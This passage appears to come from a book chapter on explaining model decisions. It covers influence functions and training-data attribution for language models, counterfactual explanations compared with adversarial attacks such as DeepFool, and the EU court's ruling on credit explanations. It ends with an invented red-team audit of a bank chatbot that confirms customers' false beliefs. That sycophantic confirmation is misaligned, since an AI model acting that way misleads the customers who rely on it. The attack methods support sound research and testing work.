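change in the loss on *z*′ ≈ (1/*n*) ∇ℓ(*z*′, *θ̂*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *θ̂*)

If the result is positive, removing the example would increase the loss on *z*′, so the example supported the answer counted as correct in the loss. Koh and Liang's scores have the opposite sign because they measure the effect of giving the example more weight. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives positive scores to examples whose removal should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

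### An example with five numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter *θ*, its estimate of the mean of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30. With the loss (*x* − *θ*)²/2 for each value *x*, training gives *θ̂* = 10. The gradient for a value is *θ̂* − *x*, which is −20 for the value 30. The Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing 30 will change the estimate by (1/5) × (−20) = −4. The actual change is −5, because the mean of the other four values is 5.

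| Value removed | Actual change in the estimate | Change predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| 8 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| 30 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

The gap arises because the formula uses the curvature of the loss with 30 still in the data. Each of the five values contributes 0.2 to the Hessian, so removing one leaves 0.8, and −4/0.8 is −5. Every actual change in the table is *n*/(*n* − 1) times the predicted one. The gap is therefore 25 per cent of the predicted change with five values, and 0.001 per cent with 100,000. It does not alter the order of the values, because the same factor applies to all of them.

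Estimating the change in a loss adds another approximation, which can be much cruder. A new case with the value 7 has a loss of 4.5 when the estimate is 10 and 2 when the estimate is 5, so removing 30 lowers the loss by 2.5. The gradient for this case is 3, so the formula predicts a change of 3 × (−4) = −12, which would make the squared loss negative, an impossible result. The formula gets the sign right but greatly overestimates the drop because it treats a curved loss as a straight line. Such scores are most reliable for small changes, as when the bank removes one loan out of 100,000.

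### Influence and resemblance

A training example can influence a model's answer about a case it doesn't resemble. Koh and Liang showed this by training logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the input's values into a probability, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a 7, because the model treated the two 7s as very different. A nearest-neighbour search would not have found these images.

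Two parts of the formula account for the difference. The first is the gradient, which is large for examples that the model still gets badly wrong, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The second is the inverse Hessian, which measures what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. An example has more influence if it pushes the parameters in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the others.

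They also compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining on all ten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest scores, the predicted and actual changes in a logistic regression's loss matched closely. They reported a match for a neural network too, but their method of retraining it turned out to matter. They removed an image and continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than training the network again from the beginning.

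### Shortcuts for language models

A model with *p* parameters has a Hessian with *p*² entries, or about 16 quadrillion for a small language model with 124.8 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full Hessian by approximating the product of its inverse and the new case's gradient, then reusing that product for every training example. The method still requires computing a gradient for every passage in the training data.

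In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply the method to large language models. They used an approximation called EK-FAC and judged the results by reading the highest-scoring passages. The scores seemed to follow surface features of the text more than its meaning, although larger models showed more abstract connections. Reading the passages can suggest such a pattern but cannot establish that the model learned the behaviour from them.

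Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three approximations that differ in how they treat the Hessian.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Nothing, so the score is the similarity of two gradients | All curvature |
| TrackStar | A table of how gradients vary together, over the training data and the queries | The curvature itself, which this table tracks only loosely |
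| K-FAC | A simplified curvature table for each layer, built from two much smaller tables | Interactions between layers, and any dependence between a layer's input and the gradient at its output |

GradSim takes by far the least compute. It is adapted from a method that adds up gradient similarities at several points during training, but Sindlinger and colleagues computed them only at the end. Without a correction for curvature, two sentences can get a high score because both push the model in a direction that most sentences do. TrackStar reduces the weight of such common directions, particularly those that dominate the queries.

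K-FAC comes closest to the original formula, and it uses much smaller tables. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature table would have about 5.6 trillion entries. K-FAC's two tables have about 10 million in total. EK-FAC adds a correction that takes another pass through the data, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction made little difference.

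All three methods in the study also compressed each gradient by random projection, which approximately preserves similarities between gradients, and scaled it to a length of 1. The scaling stops a few passages with huge gradients from dominating every ranking, but it also discards the gradient's size, which partly determines an example's influence in the original formula.

### A controlled test on grammar and facts

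Researchers can check whether high scores go to the right passages only if they know which passages the model learned from. Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a point of grammar, and removed every sentence they could find with that property from the training data. They trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. If the full model got a question right and the filtered model got it wrong, they concluded that the removed sentences had taught the full model the answer. They then checked whether those sentences ranked highly in a pool of about five million.

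The models were versions of GPT-2, an older design, with 124.8 million or 355.8 million parameters. The training data ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.

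The table shows the results for the model with 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. The last three columns give the percentage of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the target property.

| Point of grammar | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars") | 98.1 | 91.3 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
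| Words that need a negative or a question ("I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore") | 86.0 | 54.0 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?") | 58.7 | 44.5 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself") | 75.0 | 49.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its results ranged from 30.3 to 85.5 per cent. When the researchers checked their word-order filter by hand, they found that it had caught only 62 per cent of the sentences it should have, so some sentences counted as misses may have had the property.

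Facts were harder. The questions came from a set of 7,731 facts about pairs of entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for three different wordings of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues kept the facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. That left 601 for the main corpus and 3,221 for a second model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For the facts a model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities, as well as sentences that named only one if that entity was not too common.

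This removal reduced accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent on the main corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent on Wikipedia. Only 52 and 261 answers, respectively, went from right to wrong. Others went from wrong to right, which the researchers attribute to competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" removed from the data, the model can correctly answer "Prague" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

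At best, 35 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities on the main corpus, and 26 per cent did on Wikipedia. These figures are low for finding the source of a fact, but they are far above chance, since even 1,000 sentences supporting a fact would make up only 0.02 per cent of the pool.

### The comparison with keyword search

BM25, a standard keyword search method, ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses nothing from the model, so it is a useful baseline. It beat every influence method on reflexives, scoring 100 per cent. It matched the best of them on word order in questions and did worse on the other two points of grammar and on facts.

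BM25's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ by one word, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other amounts to searching for "himself". The researchers had also used such words to decide which sentences counted as reflexive. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it amounts to searching for "France" and ignoring "Paris". BM25 did much better on facts when the researchers ranked examples using only the correct sentence.

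*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) used a different test. The researchers trained the model for one more step on the ten training passages that a method ranked highest, then measured how much the probability of the model's earlier output changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the average relative change was 57.0 per cent with BM25's passages, 8.9 per cent with TrackStar's and 8.8 per cent with random ones. The researchers were promoting their own method, which scored 77.7 per cent, and they left out TrackStar's adjustment for the queries. Their test also favours passages that share words with the output, because further training on such a passage will probably change the output's probability even if the model originally learned nothing from it.

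The passages that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses were often loosely relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may have helped with "the boy hurt himself", for example. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's ten highest-ranked sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to the scaling of gradients, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Such fragments may have made "Buenos Aires" a more likely answer to any question, but they are not a source for the fact that it is the capital of Argentina.

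### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Neural networks usually have many sets of parameters with equally low loss, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. The loss may be flat in some directions, in which case *H* has no inverse, and may curve downwards in others. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the original formula is undefined under these conditions, and Barez and colleagues report that it performs poorly in practice.

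The usual fix is to replace *H* with a related table that has no downward curvature and to add a positive number *λ*, called damping, along its diagonal. This ensures that the inverse exists, but it also changes the estimate. In the example with five numbers, setting *λ* to 1 raises the Hessian from 1 to 2 and halves the predicted effect of removing 30, from −4 to −2.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

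- Retraining starts afresh and may end at a different low point, whereas the formula describes a small move from the finished parameters.
- Damping penalises any move away from those parameters.
- If the original training stopped early, training to the lowest point also improves the network in ways unrelated to the missing example.
- The formula extends a straight line where the true response curves.
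- The program only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In their experiments, which included image classification and language modelling, the first three parts caused most of the mismatch. For most networks the last two, which are true errors of calculation, were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula gives a good answer to a different question, and they named the quantity it approximates the proximal Bregman response function. To compute this exactly, one would minimise:

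(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new output, old output) − *ε* ℓ(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ̂*‖²

Here *ε* is 1/*n*, and *D* measures how far the output on each training case has moved, on a scale derived from the loss. In other words, the bank makes its finished model worse at predicting one old loan while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible.

Bae and colleagues argue that this is just as useful for finding mislabelled examples. Their case is strong on early stopping, because someone asking about one old loan doesn't want the effects of extra training mixed in. But the formula doesn't tell an applicant who disputes the record what a model trained without it would decide.

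### Noise and groups

Leave-one-out retraining is also an imperfect standard. Two training runs on the same data in a different order produce slightly different models, and the difference may be larger than the effect of one example. Measuring that effect requires averaging over many runs or fixing every random choice. Sindlinger and colleagues started each pair of models from the same parameters but shuffled their data separately, and they had the resources for only one run of each. On reflexives, the full model was right and the filtered model wrong on 354 of 1,000 test pairs, but the reverse happened on 103. Chance may therefore account for some of the 354 as well.

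Examples also have combined effects that no score for a single example can measure. If the bank's data contain two copies of the same old loan, removing only one may leave the decision unchanged, while removing both reverses it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed duplicate sentences from their main corpus for this reason.

The effect of removing one of the five numbers can even change direction, depending on which others remain. Removing 8 from the full set raises the estimate from 10 to 10.5, but removing it after 30 has been removed lowers the estimate from 5 to 4. The separate effects of removing 8 and 30 from the full set add up to −4.5, but removing both changes the estimate by −6. The influence formula, which adds the scores for 8 and 30, gives −3.6.

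### Following the training run

Unrolling methods drop the assumption that training reached a minimum. They follow a small change through the training steps that actually took place. For training by plain gradient descent, one such estimate is:

change in the loss on *z*′ ≈ *η* ∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ [(I − *ηH*ₜ) for each later step, multiplied together] ∇ℓ(*z*)

The learning rate *η* sets the size of each step, *H*ₜ is the Hessian at that step, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. If *H*ₜ is 1, as in the five-number example, and *η* is 0.1, each later step multiplies a training example's effect by 0.9, so about 35 per cent is left after ten steps. A training example's influence therefore depends on when the model saw it, which the original formula ignores.

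MAGIC, a 2025 method of this kind, may match leave-one-out retraining more closely. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test it because such methods need too much computation when there are many queries.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate unrolling is. They left an example out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and compared the true effects with the estimates. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with a more complicated procedure called AdamW. With GPT-2, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

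The results were worse for Llama 3.2, a language model with a billion parameters. The corrected method's correlation was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. The larger steps at higher learning rates make the straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over a long run. Unrolling answers the objection about minima, but it still needs small steps to be accurate. The comparison also fixes the order of the data, so it measures an example's effect in one particular run.

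### Rewriting influential examples

If the scores are right, deleting or repeating the highest-scoring examples should change a model's behaviour more than doing the same with random ones. Several recent studies of language models found little advantage over random examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this was because of which examples researchers chose or what they did with them.

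One study examined whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four language models with one to seven billion parameters. One example that should have encouraged declining was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the original response refused. The researchers then changed 2.5 per cent of the examples and retrained each model with the data in the same order.

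Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the answers with refusals, the models refused more often, and the reverse change made them refuse less often. Both effects were considerably larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

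This makes influence scores useful for choosing which examples to edit, but it doesn't support their original interpretation as predictions of what happens when an example's weight changes. Those predictions did poorly, and Luo and colleagues say that rewriting examples doesn't test them. A question about Alice's social security number may be a good example for teaching a model to decline, even if the original answer taught it very little.

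### When the methods disagree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Four used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used text representations from other models and three used shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between methods of the same type but little between methods of different types, where the level of agreement depended on the task. This pattern was stable across models.

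They suggest that earlier studies found different types of method about equally useful because the methods often agree on which of two documents matters more, even when their full rankings differ. That may be enough for someone choosing training data, but not for the applicant, because a gradient-based method would identify one old loan and a resemblance-based method quite possibly a different one. Disagreement alone does not show which method is wrong, and a keyword search doesn't estimate the effect of retraining. Still, an auditor who reports a "most influential" example should name the method and, where possible, check the result by retraining.

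### What a high score supports

A high score supports the claim that giving this example slightly more or less weight in training would have shifted the model's output in a certain direction. The score is an estimate, and the evidence for its accuracy is much stronger for simple models than for large networks. Supporting the stronger claim that the applicant would have been approved without the old loan requires retraining the model without that loan, preferably several times and with any near-duplicates removed too.

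The influence score also doesn't show which property of the example mattered. Suppose the old loan went to someone who had two employers, a low credit score and the same postcode as the applicant. Any of these could explain a high influence score. Koh and Liang partly address this with a version of the formula that estimates how slightly changing each field of the training example would affect the loss on the new case. This version relies on the same assumptions as the original. Other researchers score examples by their effect on a concept inside the network instead of on the loss.

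Sindlinger and colleagues' procedure gives stronger evidence about a property, but the investigator has to guess the property first. The bank could train one model without any defaults by people with two employers, and another without an equal number of other defaults, matched for credit score and postcode. If only the first model approves the applicant, and repeated runs give the same result, the bank has good reason to think that the second job mattered.

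## Small changes to an input that change the answer

Retraining shows what the bank's model would have decided if its training data had been different. To find a counterfactual explanation, the bank leaves the model unchanged and searches for a slightly different application that the model approves. Someone who wants to cheat the bank can run the same search and use the result to get a loan.

### One search with two uses

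Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations explain automated decisions with counterfactuals. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. None of these aims requires the lender to describe how its model works internally.

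By then, researchers in machine learning had been making adversarial examples for several years. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives one optimisation problem that yields both. The program looks for the altered input *x*′ that minimises:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) + *λ* *d*′(*f*(*x*′), *y*)

- *d*(*x*, *x*′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one, so it penalises large changes.
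- *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input, and *y* is the output that the person running the search wants.
- *d*′ measures how far the output still is from *y*.
- *λ* is a positive number that sets how much a wrong output costs compared with a large change.

### A loan model with three fields

Suppose a model approves an application when this score is at least 0, with money in thousands of dollars:

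score = income − 2 × debts + 2 × pets − 20

The pets come from an example of Freiesleben's, in which an applicant invents two of them to get a loan. An applicant with an income of 40, debts of 12 and no pets scores 40 − 24 + 0 − 20 = −4, so the model refuses her. Each of these changes brings her to exactly 0:

| Change | Effect on the score | Distance (sum of the changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 4 | +4 | 4 |
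| Debts fall by 2 | +4 | 2 |
| Pets rise by 2 | +4 | 2 |

The program ranks paying off $2,000 of debt and falsely claiming to own two dogs equally because both changes are the same distance from the original application, even though the first is sensible advice and the second is fraud.

The tie depends on the units, as the choice of nearest neighbours did. With money in dollars, the change in the number of pets would be by far the nearest. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the field's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the field usually varies. If this is 10 for income, 4 for debts and 1 for pets, the three distances become 0.4, 0.5 and 2, so the changes in income and debts are nearer than the change in pets. This order depends on the number of pets varying little among the bank's customers. If it varied a lot, the change in pets would be the nearest again.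 If more than half the applicants had no pets, the deviation would be 0 and the program could not divide by it.

The result also depends on *λ*. Let *d* be the sum of the changes and *d*′ the square of the gap between the score and 0. If the program lowers the debts by *t*, the total *d* + *λd*′ is *t* + *λ*(4 − 2*t*)². With *λ* = 1, the total is lowest at *t* = 1.875, where the score is −0.25 and the model still refuses. With *λ* = 100, the remaining gap shrinks to 0.0025. With *λ* at 1/16 or below, the total is lowest when nothing changes. The program therefore has to try larger values of *λ* or aim slightly above the threshold, and then check that the answer changes.

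### Whether the two are the same thing

Wachter and colleagues noticed the overlap and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the uses still differed in two ways. Attackers measured distance in a way that favours tiny changes to many values, which nobody can read as an explanation, and the images they produced did not belong to any realistic "possible world".

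Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Other researchers had fooled image networks by changing a single pixel, which is as short as an explanation can be but explains nothing. Others had fooled networks with photographs of printed adversarial images, so such images are possible in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of what changes. A loan applicant understands "income" and "debts", but the redness of one pixel means nothing to her, even if changing it changes the network's answer from "building" to something else.

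Under this view, perhaps surprisingly, "With two pets you would have been approved" is a good explanation of the loan model's decision, because everybody knows what a pet is. Browne and Swift accept this kind of result. They write that a counterfactual that identifies race, gender or age as the deciding factor in hiring is still explanatory, even if it only gives people a reason to disregard the decision. That seems right, and an applicant who learns about the pets has learned something important about the bank. However, the view doesn't distinguish advice from ways to trick the model, since debts and pets are equally meaningful.

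Freiesleben draws the distinction differently. He defines a counterfactual as the nearest input that gets a different output, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial example must get a different output that is wrong, and it only has to lie within some chosen distance of the original. He supports the requirement of error with a thought experiment about a classifier of handwritten digits that never makes a mistake. This classifier still has counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, the counterfactual might be a similar-looking image that really is a 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because those require a wrong output, so the two concepts must be distinct.

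The argument is sound for digits, where people can look and say what the right answer is. It is harder to apply to the loan model, where the right answer depends on whether the applicant would repay. Suppose the applicant falsely claims two pets and the model approves her. If she would have defaulted, the approval is a mistake and the altered application is adversarial. If she would have repaid, the original refusal was the mistake, and her lie produced the right answer, so the altered application is not adversarial by Freiesleben's definition. Conversely, an applicant who pays off $2,000 and then defaults has submitted an adversarial application without deceiving anyone.

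Often nobody can check which case applies, since a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Browne and Swift go further and say that such decisions have no independent ground truth. Freiesleben admits that true labels can be expensive or unknown, so he sketches an alternative definition, in which an adversarial change is a small change to a feature that has no causal effect on the real outcome but still affects the prediction. This definition gives the expected answer for the loan model if owning pets has no effect on repayment. Applying it requires some knowledge of causes, which the bank's model doesn't contain.

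His second criterion, the tolerance on distance, matters less, as he acknowledges. An attacker can claim three pets instead of two, which gives a score of 2, and still succeed. This may even be safer, because a changed answer well past the boundary is more likely to survive small differences between models. An explanation has to be as near as possible, since anything farther away may include changes that don't affect the decision. If a farther alternative also changed the applicant's gender, she would think her gender had counted against her even if the model ignored it. Applied strictly, however, this requirement rules out telling her that $4,000 more income would have been enough, because that change is twice as far away as the other two, although most applicants would surely want to know it.

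### How closely the methods agree

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the programs that people use for each purpose. They started with models whose score is a weighted sum, like the loan model, because one can then solve the problems exactly. DeepFool, a well-known attack, moves the input straight towards the decision boundary:

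change = −(*f*(*x*)/‖**w**‖²) **w**

**w** is the list of weights, which is (1, −2, 2) for income, debts and pets, so ‖**w**‖² is 9. The applicant's score is −4, and the change is 4/9 of **w**. Her income rises by 0.44, her debts fall by 0.89 and her number of pets rises by 0.89. The straight-line length of this change is 1.33, compared with 2 for changing only the debts.

The counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues uses the same terms, but *λ* now multiplies the distance. It minimises (*f*(*x*′) − *s*)² + *λ* *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *s* is the target score. With *s* = 0 and the squared straight-line distance, the change to the applicant's input is 4/(9 + *λ*) times **w**, which is in the same direction as DeepFool's change. The two changes differ in length by 0.13 when *λ* is 1, and the difference disappears as *λ* approaches 0. This difference is also proportional to how far the applicant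 falls short, so with a score of −1 instead of −4 it would be 0.03 when *λ* is 1.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove upper limits on such differences, which also tend to be smaller for people near the boundary. They also give a positive value of *λ* at which the two methods should coincide exactly, but that value comes from a line in their proof that omits a factor of 1/*λ*. With the factor restored, the methods coincide only in the limit, which hardly affects the general conclusion.

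They then tested neural networks on real records. The Adult data describe 48,842 people, and the network predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. The COMPAS data describe 10,000 defendants, and the network predicts whether to release them on bail. For each person, the researchers ranked the fields by how much a counterfactual method changed them and again by how much an attack changed them. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

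| Attack | Wachter's method, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter's method, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial examples in the last row both use a second network to generate realistic records, and both search only among those records. The table therefore shows that agreement between two methods depends more on how they search than on whether they are meant to attack or explain. An attack and an explanation that both follow gradients agree better than two explanations that search in different ways probably would.

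The near-perfect agreement results partly from the set-up. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same distance for every method, gave both generative methods the same second network, and let the programs change every field, including ones that a person cannot change. Designers of counterfactual methods often use a different distance and forbid changes to fields such as age so that the advice is useful. The experiment also didn't check whether the new answers were mistakes, so it doesn't count against Freiesleben's definition. On the loan model, his view and theirs are largely compatible, since the programs find the same points and deciding which are errors requires facts from outside the program. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models, as a bank would be if it recommended two pets.

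### What adversarial examples showed about image models

With photographs, the search nearly always finds errors. Researchers have made a turtle that a network classifies as a rifle, and a sticker that makes a network label a picture as a toaster. Freiesleben argues that this happens so easily because training pictures of different classes lie far apart, with an enormous space between them of pictures the network was not trained on. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to lie in that space, where the network has to extrapolate.

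Freiesleben describes several competing theories of why changes that people cannot see have such large effects. The researchers who first reported the phenomenon thought that adversarial examples occupied rare pockets of possible inputs that contain no training or test pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the cause was that networks behave much like weighted sums. A picture of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 values. If each has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing one value by 0.05 moves the sum by only 0.005, but changing all of them by 0.05 in the right directions moves it by 3.92. Tanay and Griffin replied that such linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples, which they attributed to decision boundaries that are tilted so that they lie close to the real data.

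Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed something quite different. They argued that ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the right label very well but that people do not use, and that slight changes to the picture can alter these patterns. The network learns them because they work. Their evidence came from an experiment with relabelled pictures:

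1. They took a picture, for example of a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat" and did the same with the rest of the training set, so that to a person the labels looked random.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

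The new network did far better than chance. Because the visible shapes had nothing to do with the labels, it must have learned what a cat is from the faint alterations. What it learned also applied to real cats.

The experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial changes carry patterns useful for prediction, but it doesn't establish that all of them do. Other adversarial examples may still be plain errors of extrapolation. The experiment also doesn't reveal what the patterns are. Freiesleben calls the question of why adversarial examples exist extremely controversial, but he partly sides with Ilyas and colleagues, saying that networks have not learned the robust concepts that people use. He therefore doubts that a better measure of distance would remove the problem. The altered dog looks almost identical to the original, so they would be close on any sensible measure.

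Hoffmann and colleagues' bird networks learned to recognise species by compression marks. Such a pattern can come from the way people collect data. The loan model's use of the number of pets could be another case. Perhaps pet owners in the old records repaid more often because many of them also owned houses. The number of pets would then predict repayment quite well until applicants started claiming dogs they didn't own.

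If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an adversarial example is evidence of what a network relies on, much as the pets are evidence about the bank. But nobody can read a pattern spread over thousands of pixels the way the applicant can read "pets", so Browne and Swift's point about meaning still holds. They suggest looking for meaning inside the network instead. In the explanation they imagine, a picture would have been classified as a "car" rather than a "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They concede that units with such a clear meaning seem to be the exception.

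### What the EU's highest court said about changed data

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main law on personal data, contained no legally binding right to an explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as a voluntary alternative. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in case C-203/22 that the law does contain such a right.

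The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes how a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

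The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow either.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it neither requires companies to give them nor says that they are always sufficient. The release also says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used, and how. For example, an applicant told only that $2,000 less debt would have been enough would not learn that the model also uses data about pets.

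A fuller answer may reveal more than the bank wants. If the bank tells the applicant all three changes and she knows the score is a weighted sum, she can work out the whole decision boundary, because three points are enough to define a flat surface. With a more complicated model, she would need many more points. The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, rather than settle the conflict itself.

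### Too many answers, and some useless ones

Even the tiny loan model has three equally near counterfactuals if pets come in whole numbers, since the applicant could also pay off $1,000 and add one pet. Real models have far more. Freiesleben calls this abundance of equally good explanations of one decision the Rashomon effect. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing people several varied counterfactuals, and they note that the nearest one is not always the most helpful. Others would pick a single one by its relevance. Freiesleben considers the question open. Whoever picks the counterfactual decides what the applicant hears, so a bank could hide its model's worst flaw, the use of pets, by reporting only true counterfactuals about debt.

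Many solutions also describe people who could not exist. A fractional value, such as DeepFool's 0.89 of a pet, is easy to spot and round up. It is harder to notice that a program has raised someone's income without changing her job, or made her younger than her years of employment allow. Designers deal with this by keeping the result close to real training cases, by holding constant the fields that people cannot change, or by using a causal model of how the fields affect one another. Wachter and colleagues suggest changing income and career together so that the alternative is realistic. All of these methods move the result farther from the original, and causal models are difficult to build.

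The advice can fail even when the alternative is realistic. Freiesleben distinguishes statements about the model from statements about the world it describes. "With $4,000 more income you would have been approved" may be true of the model today. By the time the applicant has earned the raise, she may be five years older and the model may refuse her for her age, or the bank may have replaced the model. Attackers have the same trouble. A digit altered pixel by pixel may fool a postal service's software as a digital file but fail once someone prints it on an envelope and a camera reads it at an angle.

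Advice can also change the score without changing anything the bank cares about. If the applicant adopts two dogs and truthfully reports them on the form, the model will approve her even though her income and debts are unchanged. Paying off $2,000 raises her score by the same amount, but it also leaves her with less to repay. If a bank's counterfactuals include getting a pet, it should fix the model before giving anyone advice.

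## Adversarial testing as a way to explain behaviour

Adversarial testing looks for many inputs that produce a given kind of failure, whereas a counterfactual search looks for a change to one application that would reverse the decision on it. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) lists red teaming among five kinds of explanation, alongside explanation by cases. It isn't obvious that red teaming belongs on that list, because a set of failures explains very little until somebody works out what they have in common.

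### One audit from start to finish

This case and its numbers are invented. The bank's website has a chatbot built on a large language model. A customer complains that the chatbot confirmed his mistaken belief that he could repay his loan early without a fee. An auditor with black-box access investigates.

1. She chooses a concern, which is that the chatbot confirms false statements about the bank's terms.
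2. She writes a few hundred customer messages that each contain a false statement, and varies their topic, tone and length.
3. She sends each message several times, because a language model can answer the same message differently on different runs.
4. She has a second model judge whether each reply confirmed the false statement, and checks a sample of its verdicts herself.
5. She searches near the failures by changing one detail of a failed message at a time and sending it again.
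6. She groups the failures. Many involve customers who mention that they are accountants, and others involve very long messages.
7. She states a hypothesis: the chatbot is more likely to confirm a false statement when the customer claims professional expertise.
8. She writes 100 new pairs of messages. The two messages in a pair are identical except that one includes a claim of expertise. She runs both and compares the failure rates.

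Before step 7, the auditor has only a sorted list of failures. In step 7, she states a hypothesis about why they occur, which she can use to predict how the system will respond to messages that nobody has sent yet.

The messages that suggested a hypothesis cannot also test it. If a tester sorts the failures by twenty independent features, none of which has any effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Searching near the failures adds another bias, because variants of the first few failed messages fill up the list, and any feature those messages happened to share then looks common among failures.

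### What the matched pairs show

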